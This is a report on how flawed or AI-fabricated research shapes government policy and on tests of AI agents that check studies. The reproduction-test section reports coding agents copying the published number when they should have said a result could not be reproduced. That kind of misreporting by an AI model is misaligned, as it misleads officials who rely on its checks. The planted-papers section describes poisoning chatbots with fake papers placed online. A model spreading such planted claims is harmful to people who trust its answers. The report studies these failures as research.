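They could do much of this work without access to the data. If ten people each answer a question with a whole number, the average can be 3.4 or 3.5 but never 3.45. A paper that reports 3.45 must therefore be wrong about the average, the number of people or how it describes the question. Nobody had run these simple checks, although they had been possible since the papers came out.

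The critics moved on to his other work. In 2017 the journal that had published the Elmo study replaced it with a corrected version, then retracted it a month later. The paper had said the children were 8 to 11 years old, but they were actually 3 to 5. In September 2018 another six of Wansink's papers were withdrawn on a single day, and Cornell announced that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques. Wansink resigned. He admitted some mistakes but denied fraud.

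The government would have tried to improve school meals without Wansink. A 2010 law had already led to stricter nutrition standards, and schools needed ways to get children to eat the extra vegetables. But this programme probably would not have existed in the same form, since Wansink had helped to invent it and his papers were its main selling point. Weak research therefore seems to have determined how officials pursued a goal they already had.

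The direct harm was probably small, because moving a fruit bowl costs almost nothing. Schools may have lost more by neglecting methods that work better. A randomised trial that Cohen and colleagues published in 2015 found that pupils ate more fruit and vegetables when schools employed a chef to improve the meals. Rearranging the cafeteria led pupils to take more, but not to eat more in the long run. The trial appeared before the scandal but did not displace the cheaper programme. State versions of Smarter Lunchrooms continued after the retractions, perhaps because the advice still sounded sensible.

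### Signing at the top of a form

People usually sign a form at the bottom, after filling it in. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people are more honest when they sign at the top, because signing first reminds them of their duty to tell the truth. Two of the three experiments took place in a laboratory. The third used 13,488 car insurance policies, whose holders had to report their cars' mileage. Those who signed at the top reported about 10% more miles, which looked like greater honesty because higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

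The finding appealed to governments because it suggested they could raise more revenue just by redesigning a form. Behavioural science teams inside government were looking for ideas like this. In 2014 the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, tested it on suppliers who pay a fee based on the sales they report. Some suppliers got an online form with a signature box at the top, and officials credited the change with an extra $1.59 million in fees in one quarter.

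The original authors were the first to raise doubts. In 2020 they and two colleagues reported that six further experiments had found no effect, and they posted the data from the 2012 insurance study. A group of anonymous researchers noticed problems in the data, and in August 2021 *Data Colada*, a blog run by three professors, published the evidence.

Most real drivers cover fairly typical distances, and a few drive very far. In the insurance data, about as many cars had covered 40,000 to 50,000 miles as 10,000 to 20,000, and none had covered more than 50,000. A random number generator set to produce values between 0 and 50,000 would give the same pattern. The journal retracted the paper the following month, nine years after publishing it. *Data Colada* later also reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments. The researchers associated with the suspect data have denied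 fabricating anything.

Of the four studies, this one had the clearest effect on what an agency did. No political group was pushing to move the signature box, and without the study, officials would have had little reason to think about it. It also did the least harm, since a box at the top of a form does no obvious damage if it doesn't work.

The purchasing agency had also sensibly run its own trial, which seemed to confirm the finding. Later studies failed to replicate the finding, so the trial's result could plausibly have been luck. Or the change may have worked on these suppliers for another reason, such as making the form more noticeable. An agency that tests ideas from a literature containing flawed studies will occasionally get a false confirmation, and will be more inclined to believe it because a published paper predicted it.

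### AI and scientific discovery

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a preprint about an unnamed company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. According to the paper, the company introduced the tool to different teams at random times, and scientists with access discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patent applications.

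Economists had been waiting for evidence like this, and the paper quickly entered the discussion about how much AI might speed up research and growth. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it, and newspapers covered it before any journal had accepted it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research took his doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor, who could not resolve them and alerted MIT. On 16 May the university announced that it had no confidence in the origin or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish its review, citing student privacy, so there is no official account of what was wrong with the results.

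No one has publicly traced a government decision to the paper. Governments were already spending heavily on AI for science, so it is unlikely that any policy depended on the six months of attention the preprint received. The case is more useful for showing how the early steps between a study and a decision can fail. The paper went from a student's website to national newspapers without anyone confirming that the company or its data existed. Two eminent readers believed it, perhaps partly because a large randomised study with detailed company records would have been difficult to invent by hand. An AI agent could now produce the tables, the code and a plausible dataset in an afternoon.

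### Who found the errors, and how long it took

| Study | Time from release to public exposure | Who found the problem | What they needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and growth | 3 years, 3 months | A doctoral student and two professors | The original spreadsheet |
| Elmo stickers | About 5 years | Volunteer critics, two of them doctoral students | Mostly the published numbers |
| Signing at the top | 9 years | Anonymous researchers and three professors | The data file |
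| AI and discovery | 6 months | A computer scientist, followed by an MIT review | Knowledge of the field |

None of these people worked for a government that had used the research. Most did the work unpaid, on top of their ordinary jobs, and those who accuse other researchers of misconduct risk being sued. Each correction also depended on some luck, such as a boastful blog post or authors who agreed to share a file.

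These times are probably shorter than usual for flawed research. All four studies were famous, which gave critics a reason to look, and the table can't include flawed studies that nobody exposed. Other researchers might never check an obscure evaluation that persuaded one city council.

Large numbers of automated studies would put much more pressure on this informal system. Herndon and his co-authors took 11 days to check one simple spreadsheet after receiving it. At that rate, more than 130 teams would have to work continuously to keep up with Project APE's dozen papers a day, most of which are harder to check than a table of averages.

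Critics would not need to examine every paper if they knew which ones officials were using. Overton can help identify them, but only after a government publishes a document with a recognisable reference. Osborne cited the debt paper in a speech within weeks of its release, and the General Services Administration changed a form. Overton would not have shown either use in time for a critic to warn anyone.

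Automated papers could be easier to check than the older studies, because an agent's code, data and logs are already digital and its operator could release them with the paper with almost no extra work. If Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their spreadsheet in January 2010, a reader could have found the missing rows before Osborne gave his lecture.

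## Government documents prepared with AI

Officials and their consultants now use language models to find, summarise and cite research, which can introduce errors into a policy document even when every study behind it is sound. Most known cases involve fabricated references, which cite studies that do not exist. Language models produce these because they write by predicting plausible text, and a plausible combination of author, title and journal may not match any real paper.

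### New rules on teenage pregnancy

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has about $100 million a year for organisations that work to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress requires most of it to go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluations have shown to work. On 23 June 2026 HHS published new funding conditions that would require every project to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which it defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants, according to a brief by the counties and health organisations that sued (Public Citizen, 2026).

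HHS cited journal articles as evidence that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent. Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up the seven references on the subject. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that two of the articles did not exist. Three others listed real authors but had never appeared in the journals cited. Those authors had published articles with similar titles in other journals, but those articles did not support HHS's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. Talmor did not challenge the remaining two references.

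HealthDay (2026) reports that Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", an inference he drew from how they looked. HHS did not answer a request for comment from *The Washington Post*. In Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), the plaintiffs wrote that HHS's lawyers had offered no defence of the references, though the lawyers had argued that it was too early in the case for a full discussion of the merits. A careless person could have made the same errors, but citing real authors with slightly wrong titles and the wrong journals is typical of language models.

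The references probably did not cause the policy, since HHS had already tried to impose similar conditions in 2025. A court struck those down that October, partly because the department had given no reasoning or evidence for them, and the 2026 version included footnotes. This fits the political use of research that Carol Weiss described, in which officials look for studies to support a position they already hold. It also suggests why a language model is tempting when the law requires evidence for a policy and little exists, since the model will still produce a list of references within seconds.

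Talmor's findings reached the court 22 days after HHS published the conditions. On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) blocked the new policy until a final ruling. Cooper would probably have blocked it even if the references had been genuine, because he also found the conditions unexplained and doubted that Congress had intended them. But he did not reinstate the cancelled grants, worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams. In late September nearly all of the year's money was still unspent, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026), and a Montana organisation that had taught in 21 counties expected to lay off staff. A month later, lawyers for Hennepin County alleged that the administration had illegally awarded programme funds to a contractor linked to President Trump, according to Fitzgerald's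 *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026).

### Similar cases elsewhere

The HHS ruling was not the first scandal of this kind. Two months earlier, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, had already compiled a list of cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official documents. These are some of the best known:

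| Document | What was false | Did AI produce it? | Decision at stake | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | At least 6 of 67 academic references | Probably, according to the minister | National policy on AI | Journalists |
| School report, Tromsø, Norway (2025) | 11 of 18 sources | Municipality admitted using AI | Closing schools | Local journalists |
| Deloitte's welfare review, Australia (2025) | Several references and a quotation from a judge | Deloitte admitted using AI | Changes to a system that penalises jobseekers | A university researcher |
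| Education plan, Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada (2025) | At least 15 references | Suspected | Ten-year plan for schools | Journalists and academics |
| "Make America Healthy Again" report, US (2025) | At least 7 studies | Strong signs, but no admission | National strategy on children's health | Journalists |

South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft AI policy in April 2026, the same month it went out for public comment, after the news site News24 exposed problems with its references. He said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had gone in without proper checks.

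The municipality of Tromsø was close to deciding on a plan to shut schools and had published its report in support of the plan. Journalists contacted researchers named in the report, who said they had not written the works it attributed to them. The municipality then admitted that staff had used AI and halted the consultation.

The Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the rules and software that penalise benefit recipients who miss appointments or fail to look for work. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a reference to a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. Rudge noticed that the new version often replaced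 one false reference with several others. He took this as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

The Newfoundland plan cited a film that does not exist. The same citation appears in a Canadian university's style guide as an invented example. The provincial government acknowledged possible errors in the plan's citations, but at the time nobody confirmed that AI had produced them. Two months later a local news site found false references in a Deloitte report on the province's health workforce, and Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of research citations.

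HHS had already had trouble with references in May 2025, when a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" report. At least 21 of the links in its 522 footnotes were dead, according to HealthDay. *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that OpenAI's software adds to its sources. The tag is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find references, but it can't show whether AI wrote any of the text. The White House blamed formatting problems. HHS corrected the references and said the substance of the report was unchanged.

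The Australian government likewise stood by the recommendations in Deloitte's review. If a report's conclusions stay the same after its evidence is removed, either other evidence supports them or they were never based on the references.

### Why fabricated references are the easy case

A reader can expose a fabricated reference by searching for the title and, if nothing comes up, asking the supposed author. This takes minutes and requires no data or statistical training. Journalists exposed the fabricated references in the "Make America Healthy Again" report a week after its release, and those in the Newfoundland plan after about two weeks. It took between three and nine years to expose the flaws in the human-written studies on public debt, school lunches and signing forms.

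The known cases also involved public documents with motivated readers, such as plaintiffs, reporters and parents whose school might close. A false reference in an internal ministry memo would not have appeared in the table. The cases therefore can't show how often officials rely on fabricated research, or how much harm it typically does.

Fabricated references may also be less persuasive than real studies, since an official who wants to know more will find nothing to read. In most of these cases, they seem to have lent authority to a claim somebody already wanted to make. The risk is greater when an official asks a language model an open question and believes the answer, because an invented study could then change the decision.

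A citation to a real study that does not support the claim is harder to catch than a fabricated one. The "Make America Healthy Again" report cited a real review of antidepressants while arguing that therapy works at least as well as medication for children. Joanne McKenzie, who co-wrote the review, told the news site NOTUS that it had not covered therapy. Checking only that the review existed would not have caught the error. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider such misuse more common than fabrication, and reliable ways of detecting it are still being developed.

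A flawed analysis in a real study is even harder to detect. Suppose a ministry's AI assistant finds an automated paper reporting that a training scheme raised employment, and the agent that produced the paper had picked the best of ten specifications. The paper exists, the link works, the journal or website is correct, and the summary matches the abstract. A document citing this paper would pass every check that exposed the documents in the table. Governments embarrassed by invented references will probably buy software that looks up references, which is cheap and worth doing. But the software would not catch a flawed analysis, which is the kind of error most likely to mislead a careful official.

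As AI assistants get better at finding real papers, the problem could become less visible. Fewer documents will cite obviously invented papers, so readers will lose a useful sign that nobody checked the evidence.

### How common fabricated references are

Nobody has measured how often government documents contain fabricated references, but two large audits cover academic papers. In one, published in *The Lancet* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked the references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. They found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026, compared with about one in 2,800 in 2023.

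Zhao and colleagues looked at 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, including social science papers. Their software searched for each title in several databases, ending with Google Scholar. Some real references always fail this search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen since language models came into wide use. For example, if 1% of references were untraceable before and 3% are now, they attribute the extra 2 percentage points to language models. This method estimates how many references are fake across a whole collection of papers, but does not identify which ones.

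By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in published biomedical papers were fabricated, as were 0.39% on arXiv, which mainly hosts papers in physics, mathematics and computer science. On SSRN, the social science server, the estimate was 1.91%, about seven times the biomedical rate. SSRN papers in the sample had an average of 64 references, so roughly one reference per paper was fabricated, on average.

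The untraceable references are unevenly spread. The share of SSRN papers in which at least half the references were untraceable rose by two percentage points. If those papers had reference lists of normal length, they could account for more than half of the total. Such papers should be easy to filter out, but Zhao and colleagues put more emphasis on papers with only a few bad references, which became more common in every collection and are much easier to overlook.

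Both audits found steep growth in fabricated references, but their estimates of how common these references are differ. The smallest increase that Zhao and colleagues found in the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was about two percentage points, more than five times the rate in the *Lancet* audit. Part of the gap probably arises because Topaz and colleagues counted individual references they had identified as fabricated, a stricter standard than the statistical excess Zhao and colleagues measured.

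The high rate of fabricated references on SSRN matters for policy because officials often read working papers before any journal has reviewed them. Half of the SSRN papers with fabricated references had a last author with no earlier publications. Journal review doesn't seem to help much with this error. When Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints containing untraceable references with their published versions, 85% of those references were still there.

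Zhao and colleagues expect government reports to have more of these errors than scientific papers, because reports have no journal editors and often cite sources that no database covers. This is a plausible guess, but a national report may also get far more hostile readers than an ordinary working paper.

#### Asking a model for references

Early chatbots often invented references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Later assistants can search the web, which should reduce fabrication, but Zhao and colleagues found that the number of fabricated references was still rising in late 2025. More people were using the tools, and not everyone had search switched on.

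*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and collected 69,557 references. In 3,030 responses to questions that did not ask for references, the models produced no formal citations. They fabricated references when users asked for sources. An official who writes a paragraph and then asks for studies to support it is making the kind of request that produces false references.

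The same study suggests an easy check, which is to keep only references that at least three models give. Those references were correct 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% without the filter. Fabricated references also tended to list fewer authors than real ones. These checks help to establish that a paper exists, but three models could still agree on a famous paper that is wrong. Zhao and colleagues found signs of a bias towards well-known work: in papers with fabricated references, even the genuine references were more often to authors who were already prominent.

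Looking up a title may also become less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works indexed only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no real publication. Someone who searches for a fabricated title could find such an entry and conclude that the work exists.

### Tools that summarise evidence

Many officials will learn about research from summaries, which can mislead them even when every source is real. Suppose a study of 60 schools in one city found that pupils scored slightly higher on tests where the school served breakfast. An official who asked for a short, readable summary might be told that "school breakfasts raise test scores." This leaves out the city and the small size of the difference, and it turns a comparison between schools into a causal claim.

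In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries of scientific papers by ten language models with the original papers. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, turned limited findings into broader claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries of the same medical papers by human experts.

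Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common. This seems to conflict with Balani and Panda's finding that a plain request for an honest assessment worked fairly well, but their model had to judge whether results supported a conclusion, while these models had to shorten a text, and shortening removes the qualifications. Most of the papers were medical, and companies have since replaced all the models, so the percentages may no longer apply. However, the newer models in the test were generally worse than the older ones, so the problem may remain.

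Governments have published few tests of their own. In early 2024 Australia's corporate regulator compared human and AI summaries of submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81% of the available marks and the AI summaries 47%. The model was Llama 2, which was weak even then, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

#### Policy Atlas

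Some developers are trying to show how strong the evidence is. The British innovation foundation Nesta built Policy Atlas, a tool that searches for research and policy documents on a question and groups them by type of intervention. Nesta warns in *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* that AI tools can produce fluent summaries that make weak or mixed evidence seem more certain than it is.

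Nesta first had a language model give each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell how the tool had arrived at them. In the current version, GPT-5.2 reads a document's title and abstract and categorizes it by type. Fixed rules then turn the category into a score, with five stars for systematic reviews and one for expert opinion, and deduct points for small samples in studies of cause and effect. Users can read the model's explanation for each choice.

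GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 69 (76.7%) of 90 documents that people had already classified. At that rate, an official looking at a page of 20 results should expect four or five to be in the wrong category, and reading the explanations can help spot them.

The categories describe a study's design, so they can't show whether the researchers carried it out properly. Policy Atlas gives the same base score to randomised trials and quasi-experimental studies, which include difference-in-differences studies. An automated minimum wage paper that ignored an earlier fall in employment could get as many stars as a well-run trial.

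Even so, the tool could improve on what officials do unaided, because it ranks a randomised trial above a focus group. Officials might not pay attention to the stars, though, since officials in Spohn and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored the stated method.

#### Retracted papers

A tool that only searches for a paper's title will not reveal that a journal has retracted the paper. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked a small version of GPT-4o to assess 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned the retraction or the problem, and most of the papers received high marks.

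Specialised research tools have made the same mistake. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review* asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity 11 and Consensus 18, without mentioning the retractions. By August Consensus had begun adding retraction data from several sources, and it cited only five of the papers when the magazine repeated the test that month.

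That improvement suggests the problem is fairly easy to reduce, because public databases list retracted papers and software can search those databases automatically. A tool that checked every time would catch retracted papers more reliably than many people who write clinical guidelines, though it would still miss flawed working papers.

### Planted papers

People can also put misleading papers where search tools will find them. For *GPT-Fabricated Scientific Papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched for stock phrases that ChatGPT used at the time, such as references to its last knowledge update. They found 139 questionable papers whose authors had apparently used the chatbot without saying so. More than half were about health, the environment or computing, all subjects on which governments make policy. Most were in journals that the main academic indexes do not list,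 but Google Scholar showed them alongside reputable research.

Haider and colleagues worried about deliberate "evidence hacking", in which someone such as a company or foreign government could post many plausible papers on a disputed question for people searching for evidence to find. They didn't show that this had happened. The papers they found were careless ones, since a careful manipulator would have deleted the stock phrases that gave them away.

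A later experiment showed that false research planted online can end up in chatbots' answers. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted two fake papers about it online. The papers contained obvious jokes and stated that they were made up. *Nature* reported in April 2026 that several leading chatbots had nevertheless described the condition as real. Other researchers cited one of the fake papers in a journal article, which the journal later retracted.

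The deception was much easier because there was no genuine research on bixonimania to contradict the fakes. Studies of political propaganda suggest that a lack of reliable sources matters a great deal. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), writing in the *Misinformation Review*, a Harvard journal, found a rate of only 5% with a different set of questions. They concluded that chatbots cited the network mostly on topics where better sources were scarce, and doubted that the network had successfully manipulated the models.

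On that reasoning, a dozen planted papers would hardly change what a search tool reports about minimum wages in general, because there are thousands of other papers on the subject. But they could dominate the results on a licensing rule or one city's rent policy that nobody else has evaluated. Such local questions are where automated research can most easily add something useful and where an interested party could most easily mislead officials.

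The planted papers could report real research. A trade association could have AI agents run many analyses of public data and post only the favourable ones, each with working code and genuine references. Policy Atlas rates a group of similar interventions by its highest-scoring evidence, then lowers the rating if there is only one study or very little evidence. This is a sensible protection against a single fluke, but if the tool's search covered the sites where the association posted its papers, a few extra studies would be enough to avoid the lower rating.

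## Tests of whether checking can keep pace

A ministry that receives a trade association's analysis could give the code to an AI agent and have it rerun the analysis and try alternative methods. If agents make checking a study about as easy as writing one, a large number of automated studies need not overwhelm the people who use them. In 2026, several groups tested how well agents check research, mostly on papers by human researchers.

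### Rerunning the original code

The simplest check is to run a study's code on its data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on this, using the data and code behind 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The agents had 221 tasks, such as finding a particular coefficient. The researchers removed titles and authors' names and blocked web searches so the agents could not look up the answers.

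Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Part of the gap came from old code that would not run, often because it needed missing software or pointed to folders on the author's computer. Claude Code repaired such problems every time, while Codex produced no answer for 18% of the tasks. On an older set of 28 papers, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors. When they could not, Claude Code scored 89% and Codex scored 77%.

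The researchers had already reproduced nearly all of these results by hand, so the scores measure the agents' skill and provide little evidence of how reproducible the literature is. In ten tasks, the result could not be reproduced because data or code was missing, and the correct response was to report this. Both agents did so every time when they had only the replication files. When the researchers added the published paper, Claude Code did so in 19 of 30 attempts and Codex in 27. In the other attempts, the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper.

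Another version of the test added an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex recognised the problem in 18 of 30 attempts. Claude Code recognised it in 21, slightly more than with the paper alone, so seeing the paper explains its decline at least as well as the instruction does. Ten tasks are too few to give precise rates, but a ministry can easily avoid this decline by hiding the published results from the checking agent and comparing the numbers afterwards.

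### Rebuilding the analysis from its description

Rerunning a paper's code repeats any mistakes in it, so in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) withheld the original code from an AI agent. They used 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. A language model extracted each paper's methods without its results, and the agent then wrote new code to fill in blank copies of the paper's tables.

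The three best agents got the same sign as the original for 85% to 91% of coefficients, compared with 68% for an agent that always guessed "positive". The best agent, which ran GPT-5.4 in a program called OpenCode, also produced estimates within 1.96 of the original standard errors from the original estimate for over 80% of coefficients. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce, about 14% for the best agent.

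Close agreement across a whole paper was harder. Kohler and colleagues graded each number by its distance from the original, with A for within 2% and B for within 20%. Even in the best case, only 63% of papers averaged an A or a B. People had managed to reproduce every paper in the test, so an office that investigated all those with lower grades would have raised false alarms about at least 37% of the papers. At Project APE's rate of a dozen papers a day, that would be four or five false alarms daily. When the same agent tried again, between 25% and 32% of coefficients moved by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper.

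Many of the mismatches arose because a paper left out a detail. One paper did not explain how its dataset coded political parties, so one agent assumed that Democrats were coded as 100, while another correctly guessed 200. A language model attributed the largest share of mismatches to such omissions, although human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 attributions they examined. Operators of automated research systems could avoid this problem by releasing the code behind their papers.

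People also find exact reproduction difficult. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) began with 180 published studies and compared a language model's analyses with the original findings. In the studies that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion 95% of the time, compared with 83% for people. The model's estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 40% of those studies, compared with 28% for people.

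### What a successful reproduction leaves open

If an agent reruns the minimum wage study and gets exactly −2.77%, the ministry knows that the data and code produce that number. The rerun doesn't show whether teenage employment would have fallen anyway, because the code doesn't test that.

The errors an agent can catch depend on how it checks. If an agent had rerun Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, it would have got the same −0.1%. If it had calculated the average from the paper's description instead, it would probably have included the five missing countries and found a different number. Neither approach would have exposed the false mileage in the study of signing at the top of a form, because it was already in the data file. If a trade association publishes only the analysis it likes best, that analysis will still reproduce, however many others the association ran.

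### Running the unreported alternatives

Gao and Xiao developed a method called agentic multiverse analysis, which looks for the specifications that a paper could have reported but didn't. In their 150-agent pilot, most of the extra agents only rediscovered the same choices. The new method therefore has one agent list the choices and others test them:

1. The first agent reproduces the published estimate, and the process stops if it can't.
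2. Another agent reads the paper, data and code, and lists decisions that an analyst could have made differently. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
3. A third agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It also chooses the method for judging statistical significance before anyone has seen the new estimates.
4. A fourth agent writes a program that runs combinations of the most important options, usually 100 to 250 specifications.
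5. A fifth agent reviews the program and sends it back if it finds a serious error.

Other agents compare the results with the paper's account of its choices and write the report. No agent checks its own work. Across ten papers, the code reviews found five errors serious enough to stop the process and about 40 other major ones. In one case, an agent had built a placebo test, which should show no effect, in a way that let the real effect leak into it, and the result would have looked plausible.

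The agents reproduced the main estimate in each of the ten papers, which came from a leading management journal. The table shows the share of specifications that gave an estimate in the same direction as the published one, and the share that were also statistically significant.

| Paper | Same direction | Also significant | What the result was most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Definition of the outcome |
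| B | 72% | 9% | Which observations count as independent |
| C | 95% | 3% | Which observations count as independent |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | Little |
| D, second outcome | 40% | 7% | A sample selected after the policy began |
| E | 22% | 0% | Comparisons with units already treated |
| F, main analysis | 100% | 67% | Form of the treatment variable |
| F, second analysis | 68% | 20% | Form of the treatment variable |
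| G | 95% | 17% | Data cleaning and the significance test |
| H | 77% | 0% | The significance test |
| I | 64% | 10% | A difference in trends before the treatment |
| J | 93% | 47% | An apparent effect before the treatment |

The direction of the published effects usually held up, but their statistical significance often did not. A common reason is that related observations were treated as independent. When a state passes a law, for example, a hundred counties in that state do not provide a hundred independent tests of it. Paper C made a mistake of this kind, and correcting it raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.15. The typical estimate was still about 1.2 times the published one, so the effect may well be real, but the evidence for it was much weaker than readers would have thought.

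Paper I had the same problem as the minimum wage study, because outcomes in its two groups were already diverging before the treatment. Allowing for that cut the estimated effect to between a quarter and a third of its published size. Paper A held up better, with a positive effect in all 216 specifications. That result supports a stronger claim than a handful of hand-picked robustness checks would, though the effect was probably only half as large as published.

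The share of significant results can also mislead. Nearly half of Paper J's specifications (91) supported its conclusion, but 90 of them also showed an "effect" before the treatment happened.

Five of the ten papers made an explicit claim about their analysis that their own data contradicted. One stated that the results were similar without certain groups, but leaving those groups out reduced the estimate to almost zero. All of these papers had passed peer review, so agents can evidently find problems that referees miss. How often they would do so is unclear, because Gao and Xiao picked some of the papers deliberately. They also did not test the method on papers already known to have errors or sound results, so its false alarm rate is unknown. A low share of significant results may only mean that a study had too little data.

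### Measuring how unusual a result is

The m-value proposed by Miao and colleagues reduces a similar comparison to one number. It is the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

Suppose agents run 200 acceptable analyses of a training scheme, and a think tank reports that the scheme raised employment by five percentage points. If only three of the analyses found an effect that large, the smaller share is 1.5% and the m-value is twice that, or 0.03. If the think tank had instead reported two points, and 90 analyses had found at least that much, the m-value would be 0.90. The m-value describes how a result might vary with a new analysis of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it might vary if the same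 analysis were run on new data.

For the study of immigration and support for welfare, Miao and colleagues compared 897 results from 42 human teams with the 4,392 agent analyses that had passed review. If the human results had been typical of those analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

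Miao and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting. The human teams may also have used sensible methods that the agents never tried, since about 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used. In the stock market experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT runs and human teams mostly disagreed about market efficiency. An m-value based on the GPT runs would have made ordinary human results look suspicious, whichever side was right.

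The test is also lenient. In the immigration study, the middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an advocate on either side could report a statistically significant result and still have an m-value above 0.05. An official might learn more from the range itself. Measured in effect sizes, it was 2.8 times as wide as a typical confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of method created more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents did.

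### Who decides what is defensible

In both methods, someone has to decide which specifications to compare. If most of the specifications listed for the minimum wage study don't account for the earlier fall in teenage employment, the estimate of −2.77% will look typical, and an analysis that does account for it will look like an outlier.

Gao and Xiao leave the decision to an agent with fixed criteria. An option must make theoretical sense, be statistically valid and not duplicate another one. To see how much the choice of model matters, they repeated the whole process with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company. The two models gave the same rating to 66% of the options they both listed and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers.

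On Paper H, the two models chose different significance tests, and the share of specifications supporting the published conclusion was 0% with one model and 38% with the other. On Paper I, the second model did not include an adjustment for the earlier trend, so 46% of its specifications supported the paper instead of 10%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists of options from several models because, in the cases they saw, a missing option made a paper look sounder.

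The m-values were more stable. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their comparison using Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold, although two models can agree because they both miss the same problems.

In a comparison on four papers, models agreed where textbooks give a settled answer but disagreed where several methods are defensible. Automation therefore leaves the hardest judgements to whoever approves the list of methods. For an important policy, a ministry could ask a panel that includes the policy's critics to approve the list before any agent runs it. That would make the result harder to dismiss, but it would take experts' time, which agents have not made less scarce.

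### AI systems as referees

A busy official might prefer a quick verdict on a whole paper. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals published within two years. Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published there. The model's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but its scores for originality and importance did not. GPT-5, a newer model, showed the same difference between correctness and importance.

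Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can check whether research is correct but can't judge whether it matters. Their inability to judge importance would hardly matter to a ministry, which already knows what question it wants answered. The claim that they can check correctness goes further than the evidence, because publication only shows that editors accepted a paper. Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis were published in the journals the study counted, and the others may have been just as correct. In a more direct test, which Lu and colleagues cite, an earlier model caught about half of the errors that researchers had planted in short papers.

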